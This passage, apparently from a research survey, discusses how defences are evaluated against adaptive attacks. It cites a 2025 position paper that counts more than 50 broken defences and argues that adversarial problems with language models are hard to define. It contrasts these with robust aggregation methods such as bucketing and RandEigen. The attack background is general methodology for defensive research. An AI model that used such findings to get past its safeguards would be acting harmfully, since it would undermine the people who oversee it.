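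Outside teams have found many of the failures. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) counts more than 50 published defences that later adaptive attacks defeated, but predicts fewer such re-tests for language models because of the cost. It also notes that public leaderboards for adversarial examples excluded defences that were hard to evaluate, including randomised ones. That rule would be too strict for aggregation, because bucketing and RandEigen both rely on random choices. It is fairer to repeat the runs with new random draws that the attacker cannot see in advance.

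*Position* (2025) argues that adversarial problems with language models are less clearly defined and harder to evaluate than older adversarial problems. Robust aggregation is more clearly defined and easier to evaluate, because the attacker sends a vector, the experimenter can measure the resulting model's accuracy, and small models are enough to refute a general claim.
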